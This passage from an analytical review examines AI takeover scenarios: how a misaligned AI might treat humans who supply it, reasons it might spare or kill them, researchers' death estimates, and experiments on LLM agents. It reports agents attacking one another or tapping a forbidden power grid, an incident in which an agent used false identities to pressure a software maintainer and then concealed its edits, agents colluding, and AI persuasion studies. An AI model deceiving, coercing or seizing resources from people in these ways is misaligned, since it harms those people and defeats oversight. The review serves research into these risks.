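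But a tax on AI could also create the problem it is meant to solve. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that if governments hand out the wealth AI produces, citizens will depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The paper argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI trying to seize power. Companies would replace workers to keep up with competitors, and governments would do the same to keep up with other countries. Each decision might make sense to the people making it, and each AI might do what its owner asked.

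The same reasoning applies to armed force. Today, a leader who wants to stage a coup needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep working afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have to avoid mistreating their security forces too badly, and that soldiers and police can refuse orders. People who worry about AI-enabled coups argue that AI could do these jobs, so a very small group could take over a country. In selectorate theory's terms, this would shrink the winning coalition.

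These arguments mostly concern AI that serves people. If AI obeys a small elite, it gives them wealth that doesn't depend on other people's work, as oil does for the rulers of some countries. The elite then decides whom to feed. Its own members are safe even if they supply nothing, because the AI obeys them. Some of them may also care about other people or want human company.

If the AI acts for itself, it takes the ruler's place and the elite become suppliers like everyone else. The shareholder who would have been a ruler now has the weakest position in the table, because the AI can cancel her shares, while the technician she employed has one of the strongest. The resource curse is still evidence that rulers tend to neglect people who neither supply nor threaten them, but it isn't evidence that an AI would favour the people who are powerful now.

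An elite could also bring about the second situation by trying to create the first. To seize power with AI, it would have to trust the AI and do without the soldiers and officials who might have restrained it. If the AI then turned out to have its own goals, the elite would have nobody to help it.

### Whether the rich would stay in control

People often assume that whoever is rich when AI takes over most work will still be in control afterwards. One essay in The Intelligence Curse argues that AI could permanently freeze today's power structures. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog post replying to that essay, explains that on this view nobody would be able to get ahead by working or starting a company. Everyone would also have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate, and someone 100 times richer than another person would stay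 100 times richer.

This calculation shows how much each person owns on paper, but whether they control it depends on who enforces ownership. The blog post argues that the distribution of wealth probably wouldn't stay fixed even if AI remained under human control, because voters would quite likely decide to tax immortal, unemployed billionaires. It also suggests that AI might change the world so completely that property would lose its meaning. Its example is a benevolent AI that levels out inequality, but an AI that didn't care about people could also make property meaningless.

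An AI that let the poor starve because they had no money would have a reason to treat the rich differently as long as it bought things from people, because it could spend the money it got from the rich on copper or repairs. Once it made everything it needed, that money would be useless to it. Someone who expects AI to escape human control would therefore be unwise to rely on shares in AI companies for protection. The shares might still help her before AI escapes control, if she uses them to influence what the companies build.

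### Harm without hostility

The people who sell nothing may be by far the largest group. The AI would have no reason to hate them and might never make any decision about them. They could still lose the things they need to live, because the AI would want some of the same things.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making basic goods too expensive for people even as the economy grew. Markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because people would account for a shrinking share of spending. Companies have good reason to make what consumers want when consumer spending is around 70 per cent of the American economy, as it is now, but they would have much less reason if it were 2 per cent.

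The bidding could lead to hunger. Suppose a region has 100 households that each need one unit of food a year, and its farmers grow 110 units with fertiliser made from natural gas. The fertiliser factory can afford to pay 4 for each unit of gas, but an AI company offers 9 to fuel a power station. The factory closes, and the next harvest is only 70 units.

Ten of the households work for the AI and can pay whatever food costs. The other 90 have to share the remaining 60 units, so 30 of them can't get enough to eat unless they move away or find food elsewhere. The AI hasn't taken anything by force, and everyone who sold the gas did so willingly. But the AI's generous pay to ten households ensures that any shortage falls on the others.

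The loss of supply chains could hurt people who still have money. If a factory that makes insulin has fixed costs of 1,000 a year and 500 customers, each customer has to pay 2 to cover them. If only 100 customers can still afford to pay, each has to pay 10, and some of them will then drop out as well. An AI that relied on a technician with diabetes would have to keep the factory open or make the insulin itself, but it would have no such reason to help a retired teacher with the same illness.

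Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could make some goods very cheap, such as entertainment and perhaps mood-improving drugs. It might also make energy and food cheaper by building better power stations and farms. People would then be worse off only if AI's demand for land and energy grew faster than the supply. The paper gives a reason to worry about hunger but doesn't forecast it, because it doesn't estimate how fast demand or supply would grow.

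Some people who sell nothing would be at greater risk than others. A herding family that buys little from outside and lives on dry land the AI doesn't want might hardly notice the change for years, though they would be safe only until the AI found a use for their land. A pensioner in a city would notice much sooner, because she depends on electricity, pumped water and daily deliveries of food. She might also live next to something the AI wants.

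### Families and fellow citizens

Someone might reply that suppliers wouldn't accept such a world. A technician who cares about his children, parents, town or country could refuse to work unless the AI protected them too.

This raises his lowest acceptable price but not the most the AI would pay, so the difference between the two has to cover the other people he wants to protect. Suppose the technicians in the table are a crew of 100 who need 10 in total, or 0.1 each, and that protecting another person also costs the AI 0.1. When the AI needs many people and would pay up to 80, the crew could use the extra 70 to protect 700 others, or seven for each technician. When it needs few people and would pay only 30, they could protect 200, or two each. When a machine can do their work for 1, the AI would pay at most 1, which is less than the 10 the crew need for themselves.

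This assumes that the crew get the best possible price and spend all the extra on other people. If the AI kept half of the gain, the crew could protect 350 people at first and 100 later.

If each worker could protect seven other people, that would cover most workers' close families but not most of their fellow citizens. If the AI needed 50 million workers, 400 million people would be safe, including the workers themselves, or 5 per cent of the world's population. The workers could protect many more people if protection were cheaper. To spare a city, the AI might only have to build its power stations somewhere else, and keeping the air clean for technicians around the world would also keep it clean for their neighbours. But an AI that wanted to save money could move the technicians and their families to one place.

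Competition makes it harder for suppliers to insist on protecting strangers. Suppose one of the two mine owners asks for 5 for herself and 10 for the people of the nearby town, while the other asks only for 5. The AI will buy from the second owner, and the town will get nothing. The first owner can protect the town only if nobody less generous can supply the same ore. Technicians have the same problem unless all of them refuse to work, and each may be tempted to let the others take the risk. The AI could strengthen this temptation by offering a safe home to the families of the first ten to return to work.

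Suppliers would also need to know whether the AI was doing what it had agreed to do. A technician can see for himself whether his daughter is well, but he may have to rely on the AI for news of a city on another continent.

Caring about other people can even weaken a supplier's position, because it gives the AI someone to threaten. Forcing a technician to work might normally require guards and constant supervision, but it may take far fewer resources if his daughter is in a hospital that the AI runs. T then falls, and so does the most the AI would pay him. He would be safer if his family lived somewhere the AI couldn't reach, but then he would have to rely on other people to protect them.

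## Whether a reason to keep humans alive would outlast dependence on them

A technician can bargain for his daughter's safety only while the AI wants his work. At the stage Cotra calls supremacy, removing the humans would raise output, so even an AI that ruled alone would not benefit from keeping people for their work. It might still have other selfish reasons to keep them alive. Even very weak reasons could matter, because sparing humanity might take only a tiny share of what the AI could eventually own.

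### The price of Earth's sunlight

Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that captures all its light, and considers leaving a hole so that Earth stays lit. The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so an AI that left a hole for sunlight to reach Earth would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77.

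Some people infer from this figure that almost any benefit from keeping humans would be enough to make the AI leave the hole. Yudkowsky infers that an AI with nothing to gain would close it, just as Arnault doesn't give a stranger $77 merely because he can afford to. Both inferences are correct. The AI gains by leaving the hole if the benefit is worth one part in a billion of the Sun's output and loses if the benefit is zero, but we can't work out the benefit from the size of the Sun.

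One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests that people might survive because killing them isn't worth the effort. That might stop an AI from attacking people for the atoms in their bodies, but an AI that completes a shell around the Sun would kill everyone by blocking their sunlight, without having to attack them.

The AI could also keep people alive without sparing Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that humanity would need 800 billion watts. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though the figure leaves out the energy lost in growing food. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on deaths in an AI takeover, points out that an AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It could also scan their brains and run the scans as software, which he thinks might take only a trillionth of its resources.

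Suppose having humans around is worth 100 to an AI. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented unless a source is named.) Keeping all 8 billion on an intact Earth uses resources worth 10 to the AI. Keeping 10,000 in a shelter uses resources worth 0.01 and provides 95 of the 100. Sparing everyone leaves the AI 90 better off than sparing nobody, but the shelter leaves it 94.99 better off. The AI builds the shelter, because keeping everyone else would add only 5 to the benefit and use another 9.99 in resources. An AI has a selfish reason to keep most people alive only if a small group, or a set of records, couldn't provide nearly the same benefit.

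### Insurance against failure

An AI's machines might all fail together for a reason it hadn't foreseen, such as a flaw in software they shared. People might survive the failure and be able to restart the machines. If the AI would lose a million units of value in such a failure, the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 each year, and people could repair the damage half the time, then keeping people alive is worth 5 units a year to the AI.

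Records can't repair anything, so humans are useful as insurance only if they are alive. A trained crew would be enough for most failures. If all of industry collapsed, the AI might need something like the tens of millions of workers who Cotra guesses sustain today's AI systems, plus the people who feed and look after them. Insurance could therefore justify keeping a fairly large group, but probably still a small minority of humanity.

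The AI could get much the same protection from spare machines of several designs, stored far apart. The machines would also be more reliable in one respect, since people kept alive for emergencies might decide to leave the AI switched off.

People could also endanger an AI by building a rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that taking people apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what people need to live. If Shulman is right, a mature AI could keep people alive at little risk to itself. But an AI that trusted its machines that much would have little use for humans as a backup. Humans would be most useful as a backup to an AI that doubts its own machines, and such an AI also has the most to fear from them.

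### Information about humans

Shulman also objected that Soares had left out what an AI might learn by studying humans. Humanity is an example of how evolution produces a technological civilisation, and an AI that expects to meet other such civilisations might want to understand that process. Because extinction is irreversible, an AI that doesn't yet know what it will want to learn has a reason to avoid destroying the evidence.

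An AI that wanted to study humans could learn most of what it needed from a sample. A random survey of 10,000 people usually measures the share who hold some opinion to within about one percentage point. Asking the other 8 billion would remove only that last point of error. A small group couldn't show how a world economy or a world war works, but the AI would have records of both and could run simulations.

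In one reply to Yudkowsky, a future AI answers a human who has begged it to spare Earth. It says that simulated humans would serve its research just as well in far less space, and that it can reset them to 1999, before AI had influenced them. The speech is satire, but its logic is sound. If an AI wants humans only for research data, it needs to keep them alive only while they provide data it can't get from simulations or existing records.

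Information is therefore the benefit that records could most easily provide. An AI that wanted it might have a reason to scan many brains before destroying the bodies. Some people would regard a running scan of themselves as survival, but Soares says the futures he finds plausible all involve something he would count as death.

### A good name with other AIs

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay asks whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. An AI that spread through space might meet AIs built by other species, which might be wary of one that had destroyed its makers. The reader thinks an AI could need millions of years to be sure that no such AIs existed.

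An AI could have reason to spare humanity even if it saw only a small chance of meeting another AI that cared about its record. Suppose that chance is 1 per cent, and a good record would then be worth a millionth of the AI's resources. The expected benefit is one part in 100 million of those resources. That is more than ten times the loss from sparing humanity, which Greenblatt puts at less than a billionth.

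Others replied that alien AIs might regard humans as something like rocks, which nobody makes or breaks agreements with. Killing humans would then be little evidence of how the AI treats its equals, as with the merchant who robs only the powerless. The first reader answered that the AI can't know how alien AIs will see humans, and that sparing them is a precaution that takes few resources. That seems right if alien AIs are more likely to reward mercy than to punish it, but an AI with no evidence either way has no reason to give up even a few resources.

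Whether keeping a small group would be enough depends on what the strangers could check. An AI that had kept 10,000 people alive and killed everyone else might not impress them if they knew about the killings. But the AI would control the evidence, so it could introduce them to the healthy descendants of the 10,000 without explaining why there were so few of them.

### Exchange with other civilisations

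Aliens might also trade for humans directly. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, who might keep the revived humans in a kind of zoo. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care about things like human survival, and notes that only a tiny fraction of them would have to trade for it. One reader of his notes doubts this, because the buyers would have to object to the loss of humans in particular, so strongly that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for it.

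If such buyers exist, the AI may not have to keep anyone alive until they arrive, because it could store the scans, which take up less space than people and need no life support. The deal would protect living people only if the buyers insisted that people be kept alive and the AI expected them to insist.

In a stranger version of the idea, humans are the buyers. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, imagines that people build an AI that shares their values and settle much of the universe. They run many realistic simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. If a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world and spares the humans there, the simulators give it ten real planets. If the AI harms them, it gets at most a computer to run on.

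A misaligned AI that has just taken over our world can't be sure whether it is in one of these simulations. If it is, sparing humans earns it ten planets. If it isn't, sparing them costs it one planet, Earth. Let p be its estimate of the chance that it is in such a simulation. It gains by sparing humans if

10p > 1 − p

which means that p must be more than 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

This is a form of *acausal trade*, in which the two sides never communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. The AI must also change its own goals so that it will never harm the humans, and do so before it investigates whether its world is real. Otherwise it could wait, discover that nobody was going to reward it, and take Earth after all.

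Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward with each person it killed, but would still give it two planets if it permanently left some human population alive and free. Suppose that keeping a small group of humans takes a hundredth of a planet. The table shows the AI's average gain in planets.

| Chance that it is in a simulation | Spare everyone | Keep a small group | Spare nobody | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
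| 0.1% | −0.99 | −0.01 | 0 | Spare nobody |
| 5% | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0 | Keep a small group |
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.39 | 0 | Spare everyone |

With these figures, the AI keeps only a small group alive if p is between about 0.5 and 11 per cent. If the simulators offered nothing for sparing a small group, the AI would spare everyone when p was above 9 per cent and nobody when it was lower.

Matolcsi tries to answer several objections Soares has made to this kind of trade. One uses an interpretation of quantum physics in which history keeps branching, so that people might build a safe AI in some branches and fail in others. If success depended on 75 coin-flips all going right, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed. Even if the people there offered everything they had, they couldn't secure one star in each of the other branches. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that, and he argues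 that the AI should also count branches that split off up to 200 years ago, when more futures were still open.

Soares also thinks the successful humans might prefer to spend their planets on themselves. Matolcsi accepts that some would, since they would be giving up several planets to save one in a world they could never visit. He has promised to contribute from his own share if he lives to have one, and expects others to join him. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out that other simulators might instead reward an AI for killing people, so the AI would have to judge which kind of simulator was more common.

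The proposal gives an AI a selfish reason to spare people even if it doesn't care about them. But it works only if someone else does care about them and has the resources to reward the AI for sparing them. I would not expect an AI to put p above 11 per cent just because a few people have promised to run simulations in a future that may never happen.

### Slight concern for humans

An AI that cared about people even slightly would have a reason to keep them alive without getting anything in return. Christiano thinks it quite likely that an AI would care this much. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature, helping people they hardly care about, and honouring gods they doubt exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and could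 see the chance that it cares a little being as low as 50 per cent, but not 10 per cent.

Soares replies that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something similar to humans. But it might then replace us with an improved version, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

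A reader of Yudkowsky's essay adds that an AI that cares a little about humans may not care enough to keep them alive. It might be willing to pay a dollar to save someone's life, but if it is taking the Earth apart, air and shelter are no longer free, and keeping that person alive costs more than a dollar.

This disagreement is about care rather than self-interest, but Greenblatt's estimates combine the two. He gives about an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from care or from payment by others. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance of a sufficient motive. He also says that if an AI had all the power and neither motive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of its industrial growth.

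The reader who doubted that aliens would trade for human survival estimates separately how likely each motive is to make an AI spare people. He gives 1 per cent to the AI's own preferences, 1 per cent to trade with humans who succeeded in other branches, and 5 to 10 per cent to trade with aliens. On his figures, an AI with no concern for people would have a selfish reason to spare them only about 6 to 11 per cent of the time.

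### Deaths before and during the change

Most of these selfish reasons concern the distant future, such as the possibility that aliens will arrive in a million years. But the AI would have its strongest reasons to kill people early on, when a general could still bomb its data centres. Greenblatt mentions that AI systems might not think about distant trading partners until it was too late.

A weak AI may be more likely to kill people than a strong one. Christiano thinks a very capable AI could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. A weaker AI might have to threaten people and carry out the threats, or might be unable to make them harmless without killing them. Failed attempts could also kill many people, for example by releasing a disease.

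Christiano's leading explanation for human extinction after a takeover is conflict between AI systems. Suppose two AIs are competing for resources worth 100, and each would value human survival at 1. If both slow down enough to keep Earth habitable, each gets 50 in resources plus 1 for human survival. If only one slows down, it gets 45, its rival gets 55, and the rival's factories ruin the Earth anyway. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 50 each and no humans, although both would have preferred to slow down together.

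Industrial growth could kill people even without a race. Earth receives about 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If industry gave off 20 trillion watts of heat, roughly as much as human energy use does now, and that amount doubled every year, it would about match the heat Earth receives from the Sun after 13 years. The heat would seriously endanger people well before then. Christiano considers such by-products a much more important danger than a Dyson shell. He guesses that avoiding them would delay the AI by about a month, which would matter very little to a patient AI with no rivals but a great deal to one fighting a war.

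### How many people might die

The estimates below all assume that AI has taken over. They are personal guesses, and none comes from a formal model.

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Christiano | About a 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt, first estimate | 50% chance that more than 99% of people die; about 33% that everyone does |
| Greenblatt, after revising it | 40% chance that more than half die; 20% that more than 99% do |
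| Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes | Half of all people die on average; 25% chance that everyone does |
| Soares | No figure; an indifferent AI kills everyone |

Soares disagrees with Christiano and Greenblatt less than the table suggests. He was describing an AI with no concern for humans, and he agreed that a further step is needed to show that real AI systems would be like that. Christiano and Greenblatt were estimating what would happen across all the kinds of AI that might take over, including those that care a little about humans. Shulman objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who tells them that death is nearly certain should have good grounds.

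In his notes, Greenblatt gives industrial growth a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone, the takeover itself about 5 per cent, and an AI that actively wants to kill or drastically alter people about 4 per cent. A slight motive to keep humans alive would mainly reduce the risk from industrial growth.

People most often misread such estimates by treating the survival of the species as the survival of most people. Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct only if every human dies, so his 25 per cent chance of extinction leaves a 75 per cent chance that someone survives. But he expects about 35 per cent of people, or 2.8 billion out of 8 billion, to die even if humanity avoids extinction. Averaged over all the cases, about 4 billion people die. If an AI kept 10,000 people in a shelter and killed everyone else, humanity would have avoided extinction, but a person chosen at random today would have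 had about a one in 800,000 chance of surviving.

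## How present AI agents deal with people who hold what they need

Some present AI systems already need things from people, such as a coat of paint on a shop wall or permission to change a piece of software, though none could yet put humanity in a shelter. An *AI agent* is a system, usually built on a language model like those behind chatbots, that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. If the earlier rule holds for agents, they should pay people only when robbing or deceiving them would leave the agents worse off than paying.

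### Sharing and attacking in simulated worlds

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents running on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures competing for food. Each agent uses energy whether it moves or stays still, finds more on a grid, and dies when it runs out. It can give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The instructions list these actions but don't tell the agent to survive.

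When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o often shared it and occasionally attacked. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to find. Staying still used one unit per step, so an agent could last about 20 steps alone, or about 40 if it immediately killed the other and took its energy. The other agent had nothing else to offer, and the rules set no penalty for taking its energy. T, what an agent loses by taking, was therefore close to zero, and a purely selfish agent would have attacked.

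Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the test with one more sentence in the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game." Their averages imply six trials for each model and each set of instructions.

| Model | Attacks, original instructions | Attacks, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
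| Five other models | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Most of the models didn't behave like selfish agents. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five of its six original trials. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test, although Masumori and Ikegami class them among the larger models and conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

Unlike those agents, which could harm only one another, the agents in *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) can also harm humans. Four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power a turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap an electricity grid for 10 units at a time. The agents are told that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that tapping it is forbidden because it harms people.

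Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models in 570 runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku and one small Gemini model hardly ever tapped the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it about 31 times per run when power was scarce and about 20 times when every agent started with enough to survive. Twenty taps yield 200 units, but four agents need only 52 for the whole game, so scarcity can't explain most of what this model took.

The agents almost never gave each other power. With the models that left the grid alone, only about half of the agents survived, although all of them could have survived by cooperating.

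The people who relied on the grid had no chance to bargain. They couldn't withhold power, guard the grid or retaliate, so a model had no selfish reason to spare them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's restraint was closer to care or obedience than to trade. These results are therefore weak evidence of how a more capable AI that didn't care about people would treat a supplier it needed. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might be better at recognizing a good bargain or an artificial test.

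### Mistaking a prompt for a motive

People often mistake behaviour that a prompt or test produced in these experiments for evidence of a stable motive. GPT-4o attacked less when told that it was playing a game, and Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its attacks may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. But the original instructions may simply have read like the start of a survival story, which GPT-4o continued in the usual way. Chance could also have contributed, because with so few trials a difference at least this large would appear about one time in twelve even if mentioning the game had no effect.

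Claude 3.5 Haiku's gifts are no better evidence of lasting generosity than GPT-4o's attacks are of lasting aggression. A stable motive should produce similar behaviour when the wording changes and in other situations.

In Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment, after an agent tapped the grid, the program could send it a message saying that the agent felt guilty and wanted to make amends. These messages cut Qwen's taps in the scarce setting from about 31 to 7 a run, and to 4 when the program also kept a record of the guilt. Mohammadi and Yavari call this an internal moral compass, but the experiment shows only that text about guilt made the model tap less, not that it acquired a conscience.

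In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch some treasure, which in one version lay beyond a poison zone that would soon kill anyone who entered. GPT-4o followed the order in all of the safe trials but only a third of the dangerous ones. Three models always followed it, but in the dangerous trials they got on average less than half as far as an agent could on the safe route, and may well have died before reaching the treasure. GPT-4o may have disobeyed to preserve itself, but an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had no reason to set out if it expected to die on the way.

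### Instrumental reasoning during training

Researchers can also follow one model through its training to see whether it becomes more inclined to seek power or avoid control, as the theory of instrumental convergence might lead us to expect. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 tasks to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model. The tasks tested for reasoning about actions such as evading shutdown, self-copying or deceiving people. A second model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

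OLMo was trained on preferences between answers and then, in the last stage, rewarded for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Before these two stages, 25 per cent of its answers contained such reasoning. The share rose to 46 per cent early in the last stage, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. In a preliminary test of a larger OLMo model, the share fell from 36 to 22 per cent between the same two points.

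These results count against the view that more training of this kind steadily makes a model more power-seeking. But they depend heavily on the judge, GPT-4o. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on about 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 88 per cent for the final version. A judge that never found such reasoning would have agreed with GPT-4o on 68 and 88 per cent. Gemini's agreement is therefore very weak evidence that its judgments showed the same rise and fall.

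The tasks also measured only what the model wrote. Alparslan and colleagues stress that even a high score wouldn't show that the model had a corresponding goal. Training on mathematics is also weak evidence about more capable agents trained on long tasks, where money or access could help them succeed.

### Deceiving the person who holds access

The most serious incident considered here involved much more capable models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

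| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. The agent created false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

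Like the minister who can cut off a data centre, the maintainer could give or refuse permission. AISI doesn't mention the agent offering him anything in return, and an honest bargain was hardly possible, because a conscientious maintainer wouldn't approve harmful code whatever he was offered. The agent needed only a few messages and accounts to deceive him. We would expect this behaviour when T is low and no deal is available, but it doesn't prove that the agent weighed deception against bargaining.

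One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and material it had left behind. This incident shows that agents can cooperate with one another while deceiving people, at least when they have been given the same task. It is little evidence that AI systems would all unite against humans, which Barnett doubts.

AISI's tests don't show that Mythos 5 generally prefers deception to honest dealing. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off safety filters, and not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

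Scientific American covered the incident independently in *AI agents went rogue again*, but AISI declined the magazine's interview requests. AISI says it intends to work with METR on an outside review.

According to AISI, the agent deceived people to complete the task it had been set. If so, an agent can have an instrumental reason to deceive someone without having a lasting desire for power. A more capable agent could find more ways to complete a difficult task, and some of these might involve deceiving whoever stood in its way. The incident shows that such deception is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

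### Persuading instead of paying

An AI may not need false identities if it is good enough at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, several of them from AISI and the University of Oxford, tested AI persuasion in four experiments. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), analyses 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the last experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Beforehand, each of them chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the unrelated chat, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. (An earlier version of the paper put the difference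 at nearly three times.)

The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23. That isn't a fair measure of real fundraising, because nobody could give more than £1, but it shows why a low cost per conversation matters. If a conversation with the AI cost 2 pence (an invented figure), the 21 pence gained by persuasion would exceed the cost by about 19 pence. Buying the same 21 pence from people would gain the AI nothing, since it would have to pay them at least that much.

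The same comparison applies to an AI that wants something for itself. Suppose it needs a part that many people own and would each sell for 10, and that a conversation costs it 0.1 and has a 5 per cent chance of persuading someone to give it the part. Getting one part takes 20 conversations on average, at a total cost of 2, so persuading is much cheaper than buying.

Now suppose that each failed attempt has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the AI, which would then lose 50, so each failure costs it an extra 1 on average. With 19 failures for every success, the average cost of getting a part rises from 2 to 21, and the AI would do better to pay 10. People who resist persuasion therefore protect others much better if they also report the attempt and someone acts on the report.

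If only one person owns the part, the AI can't try persuading many people, and a clumsy attempt might make her unwilling to sell. But if a failed attempt has no consequences, the AI has little reason not to try persuasion before offering money.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with elite debaters, some of them world champions. In messages about politics, the AI wrote 294 words on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. People were also poor at noticing false claims. A mine owner might therefore protect herself better by insisting on short messages and time to check them than by trying to judge the AI's honesty.

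The effects faded too. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the experiments on political views, the AI initially moved people's opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, but only 1.9 points remained after five to ten months. Fading hardly matters if an AI needs only one signature on the sale of a mine. An AI that needed political support for years would have to keep persuading people, though this might take few resources.

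These experiments involved conversations between strangers, mostly about political opinions or small donations. Someone deciding whether to sell a mine would probably have more time, legal advice and stronger reasons to resist, so we can't infer that an AI would be three times as good as a human at persuading her to give it up. But the experiments make it unsafe to assume that persuading owners would take an AI more resources than paying them.

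### Bargaining with machines

*Diagon* (2026) describes a test market in which AI agents receive tasks they aren't allowed to do themselves and must pay other agents to do them, so all value changes hands through trade. The market can help researchers study how agents choose partners and set prices, but it can't show whether agents would still pay if they could replace or rob their suppliers.

People's own behaviour also affects the terms they get. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) describes a contest for small sums in which 1,395 participants in Britain competed harder against an opponent they were told was human than against one described as an optimising machine. If people did the same in a real dispute, an AI could take more from them without becoming any stronger, because its reputation alone would lower T.

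None of these experiments lets an agent choose between paying a person and robbing her. A better test would give the agent its own budget and a task that required someone else's help, then change V, R and T one at a time. If the agent paid when it had a 30 per cent chance of being caught stealing, but stole when the chance was 1 per cent, that would be evidence that it was calculating as the rule describes. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with different wording and make sure the agent believed the situation was real.

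### AI agents that hire people

AI agents have begun to hire people, or at least to advertise for them. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, is marketed as a place where agents can pay people to do tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings that month, which offered 12,049 places at a median pay of $25 per worker. About a third of the listings were posted through channels designed for software.

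By the end of May, the market had more listings. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 genuine ones, all but one on RentAHuman. Nearly half required someone to act in the physical world. But only 72 were labeled as having an agent or bot as the employer, and these came from 20 account names.

It is hard to tell from such listings whether an AI decided to hire anyone, because a person can post through a software channel and an agent can post because its owner told it to. In February, RentAHuman labelled 300 of the 303 employers as human, including all those that had used the software channels. YeckehZaare points out that the labels can't show who designed a task, supervised it or benefited from it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, calls for studies of other platforms and periods before anyone generalises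 from these figures.

By Mehta and Deshkumar's figures, employers had filled at most about one in forty of the advertised places. One of the two researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, did it, and sent proof. The employer never accepted the application or paid. Whoever was behind the listing got the work without owing anything, which is the risk a supplier takes by delivering first.

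The site also reported 539,000 registered workers, about 45 for each place offered in February. If most of them were really available, they were in the same position as the repair crew whose rival offered to work for 12.

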